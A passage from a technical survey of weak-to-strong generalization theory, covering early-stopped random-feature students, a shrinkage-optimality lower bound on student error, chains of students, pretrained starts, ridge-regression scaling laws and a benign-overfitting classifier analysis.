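Oliveira and Paquette also calculate what happens at other stopping times. Let T_s be a time of order d^(s+1) log d, by which the student has learned the teacher's coefficients up to degree s but few of higher degree. The next table applies their result to a quadratic target (k = 2) and a teacher with d⁷ units, whose error is about d^(−5).

| Degree s at the stop | Student error | As a power of L | What dominates |
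|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | no gain | unlearned target |
| 2 or 4 | d^(−10) | L² | bias |
| 6 | d^(−7) | L^1.4 | variance |
| 8 | d^(−5) | L (no gain) | variance |

In general, the rate is quadratic when s is between k and (a + k)/2, apart from a possible logarithmic factor at the upper end. Between (a + k)/2 and a, the exponent drops from 2 towards 1. From a onwards, the student has learned the directions at the edge of the teacher's capacity, where most of the mistakes are. A student that stops before reaching the target's degree does far worse than its teacher.

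The stopping time does not need to be precise if the teacher is wide. In this example, the student can train d² times longer than necessary and still get the quadratic rate. If the teacher has only d³ units, the range of good stopping times is much narrower. Stopping at degree 2 gives the quadratic rate, but stopping at degree 4 gives no gain.

The window is hard to find in practice because the formula for T uses the target's degree and the teacher's error, neither of which can be determined from the pseudo-labels. In the simulations, the stopping time was chosen by measuring the error against the truth, so the fitted exponents describe what a student could achieve with ideal stopping.

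### Targets of mixed degree

Most functions of interest combine several degrees, and one stopping time may not suit all of them. Oliveira and Paquette also prove a guarantee for these mixed targets. If the highest degree in the target is k, the teacher has d^a units with a > k, and the student stops at a degree s with k ≤ s < a, then the student's error is at most about d^(−(a−k)) times the teacher's. The student therefore always reduces the error by a power of d, but the improvement can be less than quadratic.

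In one example, the target is almost entirely of degree 2, with a small degree-4 part whose mean square is about d^(−5), and the teacher has d⁵ units. The teacher learns both parts, and its error L is about d^(−3), nearly all of it from fitting the degree-2 part imperfectly. A quadratic gain would reduce the student's error to about L², or d^(−6). If the student stops before learning the degree-4 part, its error is at least about d^(−5) because it misses that part. If it trains long enough to learn that part, it also learns the teacher's degree-4 errors, which add about d^(−5). The student's best possible error is therefore about d^(−5), or L^(5/3). With d = 10, and ignoring constants, the teacher's error would be 0.001, the quadratic rate would give 0.000001, and the student could reach 0.00001.

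The loss is greater when part of the target is beyond the teacher's capacity. Suppose the teacher has only d³ units and the degree-4 part of the target has a mean square of about 1/d. The teacher learns the degree-2 part but almost nothing of the degree-4 part, so its error is about 1/d. Its pseudo-labels then contain almost no information about the degree-4 part, and the student cannot learn it at any stopping time. The student can remove the teacher's mistakes in fitting the degree-2 part, but this improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor, even though the teacher's error is small.

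Early stopping removes errors that depend on which random features the teacher happened to draw, but it does not give the student knowledge that no teacher of that width would have. The case where such knowledge is missing is probably more relevant to the safety problem, which concerns things that human supervisors cannot judge at all.

### What remains conditional

The L² bound for linear networks and the ReLU bound with the factor 1/√M are theorems about the networks themselves. The exponent 1.49 depends on Gaussian universality. Oliveira and Paquette's results for ReLU require more than that, because they are proved for the error formulas, and extending them to real networks requires the ratio of each actual error to its formula to approach 1. This condition is demanding because the errors shrink to zero. For example, an approximation that is off by 1/d is too coarse to check an error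 of 1/d².

Oliveira and Paquette derived the formulas for Gaussian coefficients and dropped terms that they expect to vanish. They consider the missing proof a technical matter. As evidence, they simulated ReLU teachers with d³ units and a quadratic target at d = 8, 16 and 28. The errors closely followed the formulas throughout training. These runs cover only one combination of target degree and teacher width, so the results for intermediate rates and mixed targets are supported only by the formulas.

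Part of the quadratic rate does not depend on universality. For a target of a single degree, the teacher's coefficient on the target is exactly 1 − L for any feature distribution, so the student's error on the target itself tends to exactly L². Universality is needed only to determine the size of L and to show that little of the teacher's error lies in directions the student learns quickly. A weaker version of the second claim follows from the 1/√M bound, which does not require universality.

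Both papers' theorems also assume an infinitely wide student. A finite student's own random features add another source of variance. Oliveira and Paquette expect the results to hold once the student is wide enough relative to the teacher, but they do not calculate the required width. Neither analysis includes noisy true labels or a limited supply of pseudo-labels, so the stopping times apply only to mistakes that come from the teacher's width.

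## How much a student can gain at most

For an early-stopped student, an error of order L², where L is the teacher's error, is the best possible. Medvedev and colleagues prove that when the target has mean square 1,

student error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4 ≥ ¾L²

The bound holds for random-feature models of any width, with any feature distribution and any stopping time. It follows from a single property of the training procedure, and many other procedures share that property.

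### Shrinkage optimality

A predictor p is shrinkage-optimal for labels y if scaling it towards zero never improves its fit. That is, for every α between 0 and 1, the average of (αp − y)² over the input distribution is at least the average of (p − y)². If y = x, then 0.8x is shrinkage-optimal, but 1.2x is not, because multiplying 1.2x by 5/6 gives a perfect fit.

With unlimited data, least squares on a set of features always has this property. If the features can express p, they can also express αp, so αp cannot fit better than the least-squares solution.

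If a student starts at zero and is trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with very small steps, its coefficient in each direction is (1 − e^(−λt)) times the teacher's, where λ is the eigenvalue for that direction and t is the stopping time. Each coefficient therefore lies between zero and the teacher's value, so shrinking the student at any stopping time moves every coefficient further from the teacher's.

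The third case is training with a convex penalty that is smallest at zero, such as a ridge penalty. Scaling p towards zero, to αp, cannot increase such a penalty. If αp also fit better than p, it would have a lower total objective, so p would not be the minimizer.

None of this requires the student to have the same features as the teacher, or even fixed features. A network that learns its features is also shrinkage-optimal if its output layer ends at the least-squares solution for the features it has learned.

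### The proof

The argument treats functions as vectors. The squared length ‖p‖² is the average of p² over the inputs, and the inner product ⟨p, q⟩ is the average of pq. The target f has length 1, the teacher is g and the student is h.

1. The teacher is shrinkage-optimal for f, so ‖g‖² ≤ ⟨g, f⟩. Otherwise, shrinking g slightly would reduce its error. Geometrically, g lies in the ball that has the segment from 0 to f as a diameter.
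2. The teacher's error is L = 1 − 2⟨g, f⟩ + ‖g‖². Combined with step 1, this gives ‖g‖² ≤ 1 − L.
3. The student is shrinkage-optimal for g, so h lies in the ball that has the segment from 0 to g as a diameter. Its centre is g/2 and its radius is ‖g‖/2.
4. The squared distance from f to that centre is (1 + L)/2 − ‖g‖²/4. The distance from f to the nearest point of the ball is the square root of this, minus ‖g‖/2.
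5. This distance is smallest when ‖g‖ is as large as step 2 allows. Substituting ‖g‖² = 1 − L gives ½(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L)), and squaring it gives the bound.

The simpler form follows because the bound equals 4L²/(√(1 + 3L) + √(1 − L))², and the sum of the two roots is at most 4/√3. Both forms equal 1/3 at L = 2/3.

### What the bound rules out

The table compares the bound with the error of an ideal student, whose only feature is the target. With a least-squares teacher, this student learns (1 − L)f and has an error of L². The last column gives the highest possible PGR when the ceiling model is perfect.

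| Teacher error L | Lowest possible student error | Student whose only feature is the target | Highest PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

A teacher with an error of 0.9 is barely better than a model that always predicts zero. Its output has a mean square of at most 0.1 (step 2), so it is close to zero. A student that can only shrink the teacher's output also stays close to zero, even if the student's features are perfect.

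The ideal student does not reach the bound. At L = 0.5, the student with the lowest error has a single feature, tilted about 13 degrees from the target towards the teacher. It learns some of the teacher's mistake but also a larger share of the target. Designing that feature would require knowing both the target and the teacher's mistake.

Oliveira and Paquette find a slightly higher limit, L² itself, for their error formulas. They consider how much of the target the teacher misses in each direction. If p_k is direction k's share of the target's mean square and m_k is the fraction of the target's coefficient that the average teacher lacks there, then

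teacher error = Σ p_k m_k

student error ≥ Σ p_k m_k²

An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the second sum is at least L². The two are equal only if the teacher misses the same fraction of every coefficient, so the quadratic rate is a best case. For example, if a teacher misses a tenth of every coefficient, its error is 0.1 and its student's limit is 0.01. If the teacher instead learns 90% of the target's mean square perfectly and none of the rest, its error and its student's limit are both 0.1.

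The bound also applies only to squared error. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the student learns 0.1f, where f is the target. Its squared error is 0.81, but its accuracy is 100% because its output has the correct sign on every input. The bound is therefore compatible with Wu and Sahai's classifier, which learns from nearly random labels. The student in this example is wrong only about the scale of the target, which the pseudo-labels understate. Multiplying its output by 10 would remove the squared error, and a single noiseless true label would be enough to find that factor.

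### Teachers that overshoot

Step 1 holds only if the teacher is shrinkage-optimal for the truth over the whole input distribution. Fitting a finite, noisy sample by least squares guarantees this only on that sample. The earlier teacher x₁ + 0.3x₂, with target x₁, violates the condition. Its squared length is 1.09 and its inner product with the target is 1, so shrinking it would reduce its error. Step 1 therefore fails, and this teacher can produce a perfect student even though the bound would put the student's error at 0.0075 or more.

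Moniri and Hassani's under-regularized teachers are exactly those that lack the property, since their coefficient vectors are too long relative to their overlap with the true coefficients. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, the error of an overfitted teacher stays constant as its sample grows while its student's error falls to zero, so no limit of the form ¾L² could hold there.

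With the best ridge penalty, Moniri and Hassani's teacher has the property again. In their example with 500 features, this teacher's error is 0.236, and a student with well-aligned pretrained features reduces it to 0.089. The bound for this teacher is 0.047, so if the student had unlimited pseudo-labels and its penalty were still smallest at zero, better features could reduce its error by about half at most.

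### Chains of students

One proposal for supervising very capable models is to use a chain in which each student teaches a slightly stronger one. Medvedev and colleagues' bound for such chains is weaker, at ¼L², where L is still the first teacher's error.

The stronger bound can fail because shrinkage optimality does not carry over from one link to the next. With L = 0.5, the teacher has length 0.71 and points 45 degrees away from the target. A student whose only feature is the target projects the teacher onto it and has an error of 0.25. Adding an intermediate student whose only feature lies halfway between the teacher and the target replaces this projection with two, each of which turns the function by 22.5 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.92. The final student then learns 0.60f, with an error of 0.157, below the single-student limit of 0.19. It is shrinkage-optimal for the intermediate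 student but not for the original teacher, because scaling it down would bring it closer to that teacher.

A weaker property does carry over, which is that no student is longer than its own teacher. The last student's length is therefore at most √(1 − L), and its distance from the target is at least 1 − √(1 − L). This gives

final student error ≥ (1 − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¼L²

The limit is 0.0026 for L = 0.1, 0.086 for L = 0.5 and 0.47 for L = 0.9. A chain can approach it by rotating the function through many tiny angles, which loses almost no length. In the example above, ten projections give an error of 0.099. However, this requires a sequence of features that leads from the teacher to the true function. If all the students are infinitely wide networks with the same feature distribution, each only rescales the same directions, so the single-student bound applies to the whole chain.

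So for small L, even an endless chain can lower the limit by only about a factor of four. It cannot improve on the quadratic rate or produce an accurate final student from a nearly useless first teacher.

Experiments with chains have had mixed results. Burns and colleagues inserted two intermediate models between teacher and student, with 50,000 new chess puzzles at each step. PGR rose, especially for the larger students. In preliminary tests, the same approach helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a chain of Qwen3 models for strategy games, starting from the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The final 14-billion-parameter student scored 39.1 with plain training and 48.2 when a learned filter selected the pseudo-labels at each step. The filtered chain also beat training on true labels with the same budget. But these students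 were pretrained, so the bound may not apply to them.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Medvedev and colleagues note that their bound does not cover a student that starts with a pretrained output layer or is penalized for moving away from it. Such a student is pulled towards its starting function h₀ instead of towards zero. The bound still applies to a student with pretrained features if its output layer is new and starts at zero.

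With gradient flow from h₀, the student's error in each direction is a weighted average of two errors:

(1 − e^(−λt)) × teacher's error + e^(−λt) × starting error

Suppose the target has two uncorrelated parts, each with a mean square of 0.5. The teacher's predictions equal the first part and the pretrained student's equal the second, so both have an error of 0.5. If the eigenvalues are 1 for the first part and 0.01 for the second, then at time 5 the student has learned 99.3% of the first part and forgotten 4.9% of the second, which leaves an error of 0.0012. A student that started from zero could not get below 0.5 at any stopping time, because the pseudo-labels contain nothing about the second part.

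The geometric proof extends to this case if h₀ takes the place of zero. Let E₀ be the error of h₀, and let c be the average product of the teacher's error and the starting error, (g − f)(h₀ − f). If c is positive,

student error ≥ (√(L + E₀ + 2c) − √(L + E₀ − 2c))² / 4

With a zero start and a least-squares teacher, E₀ is 1 and c is L, which gives the original bound. If c is zero or negative, the limit disappears. For two models with errors of 0.5 each, the limit is 0.2 when their errors have a correlation of 0.8, 0.067 at a correlation of 0.5, and zero when they are uncorrelated. This may partly explain why Goel and colleagues saw larger gains when the teacher and the untrained student were less similar, although their measure concerns classification.

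A student can escape the bound and still be inaccurate. In the two-part example, if both parts had the same eigenvalue, training would average the two functions, and the lowest error would be 0.25. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) models brief training on weak labels as a compromise between the source data and those labels, and reaches a similar conclusion. Both are biased, and mixing them does not generally recover the true function.

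The advantage of a good start also fades during training. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a target that depends on one direction of the input, and represent pretraining as an initial estimate of that direction. If the estimate is close enough, the student improves at first, then stalls at a level set by the teacher's bias. For students with fixed features, the bound applies again if training continues until they fit unlimited pseudo-labels as well as their features allow.

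### How far this exempts language models

Fine-tuned language models rarely start from zero, but their starting functions are not always informative. The experiments by Burns and colleagues include three cases.

For chess, the students kept their ability to predict moves, and their pretraining data included games in the same notation. The exception therefore fully applies, since they started with real knowledge of the task. Yet some students with much weaker teachers did worse on the puzzles than the same models without fine-tuning. The bound did not limit these students, but they lost some of their prior knowledge when they were trained on the pseudo-labels.

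For the yes-or-no language tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced the output layer with a two-output layer, initialized with the pretrained weights for the tokens "0" and "1". How much this initialization helps probably depends on the model's size. On seven of the tasks, they also prompted models to answer 0 or 1 without fine-tuning them. Models of most sizes did poorly, but accuracy rose sharply for the largest ones.

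For reward modelling, the new output layer started with the weights of an arbitrary token. The initial function was therefore not zero, but there was no particular reason to expect it to reflect human preferences, so the exemption is little more than a technicality here. Reward modelling also had the lowest PGR of the tasks, which fits the theory, though the tasks differ in many other ways.

The bound's numerical values do not apply to any of these tasks, because the experiments measured accuracy and the classifiers were not trained on squared error. The bound is more useful as a reason to report a student's score before fine-tuning alongside its PGR. A chess student, for example, can have a positive PGR and still be worse at the puzzles than before fine-tuning.

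Future models may not start with useful answers on the tasks that matter most for safety. Burns and colleagues warn that many of their test tasks probably appeared in the pretraining data in some form, whereas superhuman abilities may be only latent in a model. If a student has such an ability in its features but not in its initial answers, it is much closer to the zero-start case that the bound describes.

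## When the student's error falls at a faster rate than the teacher's

The ¾L² limit does not apply when the teacher is overfitted. The student can then improve enough to change the scaling law, which is the power of the sample size at which the error falls. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), Wu, Chen, Misiakiewicz and Mondelli work out when a student's error falls at a faster rate than its teacher's. No student improves on the rate of a well-tuned teacher, and the "strong" student in these results is always more heavily regularized than the teacher.

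### The setting

Both models are random-feature networks fitted by ridge regression. The teacher has M_t random features and a penalty λ_t, and it fits n true labels with noise variance σ². The student draws M_s features of its own from the same distribution and fits the teacher's outputs on N fresh inputs, with a penalty λ_s. The feature counts, sample sizes and penalties are all finite, unlike in the analyses of early stopping. The penalty here is added to the sum of the squared residuals, not their average, so λ/n corresponds to the earlier λ.

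The random features define directions and eigenvalues as they did for early stopping. Two assumptions, known as the source and capacity conditions, make the problem tractable:

capacity: the eigenvalue of direction k is k^(−α), with α > 1

source: the target's squared coefficient on direction k is k^(−(1+2αr)), with r > 0

A larger α means the features fade faster from one direction to the next. A larger r means a smoother target, with more of its variation in the strong directions. The part of the target outside the first K directions has a mean square of order K^(−2αr). If α = 2 and r = 1/2, the first 10 directions leave out about 0.4% of the target's mean square, and the first 100 leave out about 0.004%.

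### Counting the directions a model fits

Shortages of labels and of features each act like a penalty, as in the earlier models. Together with an explicit penalty, they give an effective penalty μ that solves

μ = (λ/n) / [(1 − D/n)(1 − D/M)], where D = Σ k^(−α)/(k^(−α) + μ)

D is the effective number of directions that the model fits. A direction with an eigenvalue far above μ adds almost 1 to D, and one far below μ adds almost nothing. D cannot exceed the number of labels or the number of features. With power-law eigenvalues, the teacher's D_t is of the same order as the smallest of

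(n/λ_t)^(1/α), n and M_t

and the student's D_s is of the same order as the smallest of (N/λ_s)^(1/α), N and M_s. Wu, Chen and colleagues write these numbers as powers of the number of true labels, D_t = n^(z_t) and D_s = n^(z_s). With a million true labels, z = 1/3 means 100 directions and z = 0.8 means about 63,000.

### The teacher's error

Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, had already worked out the error of a single model of this kind. Apart from constant factors, it has three parts:

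missed signal: D_t^(−2α·min(r, 1))

feature error: (D_t/M_t) × D_t^(−2α·min(r, 1/2))

label noise: σ²D_t/n

The missed signal is mostly the part of the target that lies outside the fitted directions. It stops improving at r = 1 because a ridge penalty also shrinks the strongest coefficients slightly. The feature error comes from having a limited number of random features. Label noise adds about σ²/n for each fitted direction. Because both papers average only over label noise, they call the missed signal and the feature error bias. Oliveira and Paquette would count the randomness of the features as variance.

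Fitting more directions reduces the missed signal but adds noise. The two balance when D_t = n^(1/(1+2αR)), with R = min(r, 1), and the error is then of order n^(−2αR/(1+2αR)) if the model is wide enough. For r up to 1, this is the minimax rate, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster rate for all targets this smooth.

For α = 2 and r = 1/2, Defilippis and colleagues show that a width of n^(1/3) features is enough, whereas the best earlier guarantee required n^(2/3). With a million labels, that is 100 features instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

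### What the student inherits

The student's error formula is again a deterministic equivalent. It depends on the eigenvalues, the target's coefficients, the noise level and the six sizes and penalties. One group of terms gives the error that would remain if the true labels were noiseless, including any error the student adds. The other group gives the share of the teacher's label noise that remains after the second fit.

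If D_s is at least D_t, the student fits everything that the teacher fitted. Its label noise is then of the same order as the teacher's and its bias is at least as large, so its error cannot fall faster. A better rate therefore requires z_s < z_t. In that case, the label noise in the student is of order

σ²(D_s/n)(1 + D_t/N)

The student keeps the teacher's noise in the D_s directions that the student fits. The rest of the teacher's noise acts like noise in the pseudo-labels and averages out as N grows. The variance formula of Dong and colleagues has the same form when the teacher's features include all of the student's.

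From these formulas, Wu, Chen and colleagues derive when the student's exponent can be better:

1. If the teacher has the best possible exponent, no student improves on it. The student may still have a lower error by a constant factor.
2. If the teacher's error is mostly label noise, and the noise level does not shrink with n, some student always has a better exponent.
3. If the teacher's error is mostly bias, a better exponent is possible only in some cases, all of which need a smooth target and a student wider than its teacher.

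### A noisy teacher with a million labels

With α = 2 and r = 1/2, the missed signal is of order D^(−2) and the best possible error is of order n^(−2/3). Suppose the teacher is very wide and has a million true labels with noise variance 1, but its penalty is only n^(−0.6), or 0.00025. It fits about n^0.8 directions, so its error is about n^(−0.2), or 0.06, almost all of it from label noise. The table gives the error of a wide student with a million pseudo-labels, ignoring constant factors.

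| Student's penalty λ_s | Directions fitted | Missed signal | Label noise | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | under 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.00025 | 63,000 | under 0.000001 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With a penalty of 100, the student has z_s = 1/3, and its error is of order n^(−2/3), or 0.0001. The teacher's noise is spread over 63,000 directions. The student keeps only 100 of them, which contain almost all of the signal and about 1/630 of the noise.

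Any penalty λ_s between n^(−0.6) and n^0.8 (0.00025 to about 63,000 when n is one million) makes the student's error fall at a faster rate than the teacher's, though only one choice gives the fastest rate.

In this example, the student is "strong" only in its accuracy. Its penalty is 400,000 times the teacher's, and it needs only about 100 features, while the teacher needs at least 63,000 to fit as many directions as it does. But the student needs on the order of D_t pseudo-labels to average out the noise that it cannot fit. With 1,000 pseudo-labels and 100 fitted directions, its error would be about 0.006.

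A more extreme teacher has at least n features and such a small penalty that it fits about n directions. Label noise then keeps its error at order σ² however large n becomes. Its student can still reach n^(−2/3) by keeping n^(1/3) of those directions. The student can also gain when the teacher's penalty is less badly chosen. If λ_t stays at 1 as n grows, the teacher fits √n directions and has an error of order n^(−1/2), or 0.001 at a million labels, so a student's error could still fall at a faster rate.

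Raising the teacher's penalty to 100 would achieve the same rate without a student. Moniri and Hassani also studied under-regularized teachers like this one, but in their proportional limit the student improves on the teacher only by a constant factor. Here the number of useful directions grows much more slowly than the number of noisy ones, so the improvement grows with n.

### A teacher with too few features

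The third case is the closest to weak-to-strong generalization in the usual sense, because the student must be wider than the teacher. The student must also be more regularized, so it misses more of the signal. It can therefore outperform the teacher only by removing some other error, which must be the teacher's feature error if label noise is not the main problem.

Feature error can exceed the missed signal only if r is above 1/2. For smaller r, it equals the missed signal times D_t/M_t, a ratio of at most 1. For larger r, it is D_t^(1−α)/M_t, which can be much larger than the missed signal. Feature error lies mostly in the weakest directions that the teacher fits, so with enough labels at both stages, a student that fits fewer directions keeps only about (D_s/D_t)^(α+1) of it.

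The student's own features add an error of D_s^(1−α)/M_s. Since α is above 1, this error grows when the student fits fewer directions. The student must therefore have more features than the teacher, or this error would cancel the gain.

For example, let α = 2 and r = 1, with a million labels at each stage and noise variance 1. The teacher has 63 features (n^0.3) and a negligible penalty, so it fits 63 directions. The student has about 4,000 features (n^0.6) and a penalty of about 4,000, so it fits 16 directions. The table gives the errors in millionths, again ignoring constants.

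| Source of error | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Missed signal | 0.06 | 16 |
| Teacher's features | 251 | 4 |
| Student's features | none | 16 |
| Label noise | 63 | 16 |
| Total | 314 | 52 |

If the sizes grow as these powers of n, the teacher's error falls as n^(−0.6) and the student's as n^(−0.8), which is the best rate for this target. The teacher would need more features to improve, because raising its penalty would increase its feature error and lowering it would change almost nothing.

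The student's error can fall at a faster rate than the teacher's even when the true labels are noiseless. The paper's conditions are too strict in that setting, because they still limit an error term that is zero. With the same α and r, a teacher with √n features, noiseless labels and no effective penalty has an error of order 1/n. The paper's formula gives an error of order n^(−1.3) for a student with n features, n pseudo-labels and z_s = 0.4, although the stated conditions rule this student out.

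Wu, Chen and colleagues also write that this kind of gain disappears when pseudo-labels are unlimited. That is true if the penalty λ_s stays fixed while N grows, because its effect then becomes negligible. If λ_s grows in proportion to N, the student in the table still fits 16 directions and keeps its advantage.

A ridge penalty works by the same mechanism as early stopping but separates strong directions from weak ones less sharply. Suppose data are unlimited, α = 2 and r is at least 1, so the teacher's error L comes almost entirely from its limited width. By the exponents above, the best ridge student's error scales as L^1.43. For the same eigenvalues and r at least 3, the formulas of Oliveira and Paquette give an error that scales as L² for an early-stopped student.

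### Why ridgeless regression gave a negative result

Ildiz and colleagues assumed the same kind of power laws and proved that even the best labels cannot improve the exponent. The two papers make different comparisons, although Wu, Chen and colleagues present their result as a reversal of this one. Ildiz and colleagues compared their student with one trained on the same number of true labels, and assumed that the label noise shrinks as the sample grows. The newer paper compares the student with its teacher, and its largest gains come from noise that does not shrink.

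The two papers are compatible on whether pseudo-labels can beat true labels. In the newer one, the best exponent for a student trained on pseudo-labels equals that for a model trained directly on the n true labels, so a student improves on its teacher's rate only when that rate is worse than the best achievable with those labels.

The penalty still matters. A very wide student without one fits as many directions as it has pseudo-labels, so D_s = N. If N is at least D_t, the student copies all of the teacher's noise. If N is smaller, the formula for its label noise gives

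σ²(N/n)(1 + D_t/N) = σ²(N + D_t)/n

which is still at least the teacher's σ²D_t/n. As in the earlier ridgeless analysis, the part of the teacher that the student does not learn still distorts its other coefficients. Having too few pseudo-labels is therefore no substitute for a penalty if the aim is a better exponent.

The paper's discussion of very wide models includes such a student, with almost no penalty and N below D_t, among those that improve the scaling law. This contradicts the paper's own theorem, in which the student has the same noise exponent as the teacher. A narrow student, with far fewer features than pseudo-labels, can do without a penalty because it cannot fit all the pseudo-labels exactly, and its width rather than a penalty limits D_s.

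### How well the formulas describe actual students

The guarantee for the teacher's formula is multiplicative. Under suitable conditions, the teacher's actual error differs from the formula's value by a small fraction of that value, typically around 1/√n + 1/√M_t. The guarantee therefore remains informative when the error is tiny.

Wu, Chen and colleagues prove only an additive guarantee for the student. Its actual error typically differs from the predicted error by at most about 1/√m, where m is the smallest of n, N, M_t and M_s. This bound stays the same even if the student's error is much smaller. In the example with a million labels, it allows a deviation of about 0.001, ten times the predicted student error of 0.0001. More generally, the guarantee cannot establish any rate faster than n^(−1/2) for actual students, including the n^(−2/3) rate.

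It does cover some cases in which the best rate is slow, with r close to 0 and α close to 1. These include cases where the student improves on the teacher's exponent and cases where the student reaches the minimax rate while the teacher's error stays constant. Wu, Chen and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a multiplicative guarantee holds in many more cases.

Both guarantees also assume that certain sums over the features stay close to their averages. Defilippis and colleagues acknowledge that many nonlinear models violate this assumption. Simulations with nonlinear features are therefore useful evidence, and Wu, Chen and colleagues ran two sets:

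| | Synthetic data | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | independent Gaussian numbers | images of handwritten digits |
| Labels | an S-shaped function (erf) of one random direction, plus noise | from the dataset |
| Random features | tanh of a random weighted sum | erf of a random weighted sum |

The first set of experiments varied the number of features for three penalties at a fixed sample size, and the second did so for three sample sizes at a fixed penalty. In both, the teacher and the student had the same number of features and the same number of training examples, and the teacher's penalty was half the student's. The student's error, averaged over ten runs, closely followed the formula throughout.

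These runs show that the formula can be accurate outside the theorem's assumptions. They do not test the scaling laws, because Wu, Chen and colleagues estimated the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from a large dataset instead of assuming power laws. The plots include only the students' errors, so they do not show whether any student beat its teacher.

A separate simulation tested the exponents using Gaussian features in 20,000 dimensions that follow the assumed power laws. Averaged over 25 runs, the results agreed with the theory in three situations. The teacher's error stayed flat as n grew when label noise dominated it, while a well-tuned student followed the minimax rate. With noiseless labels, two of three students improved on the teacher's exponent. When the teacher had the best penalty, no student improved on its exponent. This is good evidence that the missing multiplicative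 guarantee is a gap in the proof and not a failure of the formula, at least for Gaussian features. The experiments did not test whether the exponents also hold for nonlinear features or real data.

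## Learning a classifier from labels that look random

On yes-or-no questions, only the sign of a prediction matters, so a student can improve on its teacher far more than the squared-error results suggest. Wu and Sahai prove that a linear classifier's accuracy can approach 100% when all its training labels come from a teacher whose accuracy approaches 50%. The student fits all of these labels exactly, including the wrong ones.

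### Benign overfitting

A model that fits noisy labels exactly can still predict well if fitting the noise has little effect on its predictions for new inputs. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) gives conditions for this in minimum-norm interpolation. Roughly, the number of directions in which the inputs vary strongly should be small compared with the number of labels, and the low-variance directions should far outnumber the labels.

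Suppose the target equals a single input with variance 1, and 10,000 other inputs have variance 0.0001 each. There are 100 labels, with noise variance 1. The minimum-norm solution fits all 100 noisy labels exactly, yet its expected error against the truth is only about 0.02. The weak inputs act like a small ridge penalty, which shrinks the real coefficient by about 1%. Their 10,000 tiny coefficients also fit nearly all of the label noise, but the effects of these coefficients mostly cancel on a new input, adding about 100/10,000, or 0.01, to the error. The other 0.01 is the ordinary error from estimating one coefficient with 100 labels. If only 200 weak inputs shared the same total variance, fitting the noise would add about 1 to the error, equal to the variance of the label noise.

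*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that in regression with squared error, interpolation generally stops being benign when the true function is not linear in the inputs. Labels of +1 and −1 are never linear in Gaussian inputs. But a classifier only has to get the sign right, and *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) finds conditions under which interpolation fails at regression but succeeds at classification. Wu and Sahai build on the same two-level model of the inputs.

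### Two levels of variance

The teacher has n true labels, and every other size is a power of n. The student has d = n^p features. Of these, n^r are "favored" and have variance of about n^(p−q−r), while the rest have variance of about 1. Together, the favored features account for a share n^(−q) of the total variance, so a larger q favors them less. The true label is the sign of one favored feature, x*.

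The teacher uses a subset of the student's features, so the student could represent the teacher exactly. The teacher scales these features by its own parameters p_w, q_w and r_w. It also favors x*, but usually less strongly than the student does. The table gives an example with n = 1,000.

| | Weak teacher | Strong student |
|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | 1.5, 1.05, 0.4 | 3, 0.9, 0.8 |
| Features | 31,600 | 1 billion |
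| Favored features | 16 | 251 |
| Variance of a favored feature | 1.4 | 7,900 |
| Favored share of total variance | 0.07% | 0.2% |

The teacher fits its n true labels by minimum-norm interpolation. It then labels m = n^u fresh inputs with the sign of its output, so the pseudo-labels are +1 or −1, with no measure of confidence. The student fits those m pseudo-labels, also by minimum-norm interpolation.

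### Survival and contamination

With x* rescaled to variance 1, a linear classifier's output on a new input is

survival × x* + contamination × g

where g is a standard Gaussian variable independent of x*. Survival is how much of the true feature remains in the classifier, and contamination is the combined size of everything else. Accuracy depends only on their ratio R:

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan(R)

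To see why, we can draw x* and g as the two axes of a plane. The true label changes sign across one line through the origin, and the classifier's prediction changes sign across another. The angle θ between the lines satisfies tan θ = 1/R. A Gaussian point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so it falls between the lines, where the two signs differ, with probability θ/π. The accuracy is therefore 1 − θ/π, which is 53% for R = 0.1, 75% for R = 1, and 97% for R = 10.

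Wu and Sahai's estimate of the ratio goes roughly as follows, ignoring constants. Here ρ is the correlation between the teacher's output and x*.

1. With so many low-variance features, the student's training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each has a squared length of about d. The minimum-norm solution is then close to a simple average: multiply each input by its label, add up the results and divide by d.
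2. The pseudo-labels agree with the sign of x* slightly more often than they disagree. Over m labels, this produces a survival of about ρn^(u−q−r).
3. The other favored features correlate with the labels by chance, which produces contamination of about n^(u−q−r) × n^((r−u)/2).
4. The unfavored features do the same and add about n^((u−p)/2).

The student's ratio is therefore about

R = ρ × the smaller of n^((u−r)/2) and n^((u+p−2(q+r))/2)

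R increases with the number of pseudo-labels m, because the true signal grows in proportion to m while chance correlations grow only as √m. The student amplifies x* so strongly that even a small ρ can be enough.

The same steps apply to the teacher, with u = 1, ρ = 1 and its own parameters. In the example, its ratio is about n^(−0.2), which tends to zero as n grows. (The paper's formula for binary accuracy omits a factor of ½ in this exponent.) Ignoring constants, the teacher's accuracy is about 58% with 1,000 true labels and 52% with a million. Accuracy falls because, in this model, the number of features grows faster than the number of labels.

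Turning this estimate into a proof takes more work because the teacher's labels depend on all of its features. Earlier analyses assumed that the labels depend on a single feature, so Wu and Sahai had to bound the effect of each feature.

### The two phases

The theorem compares u with a threshold:

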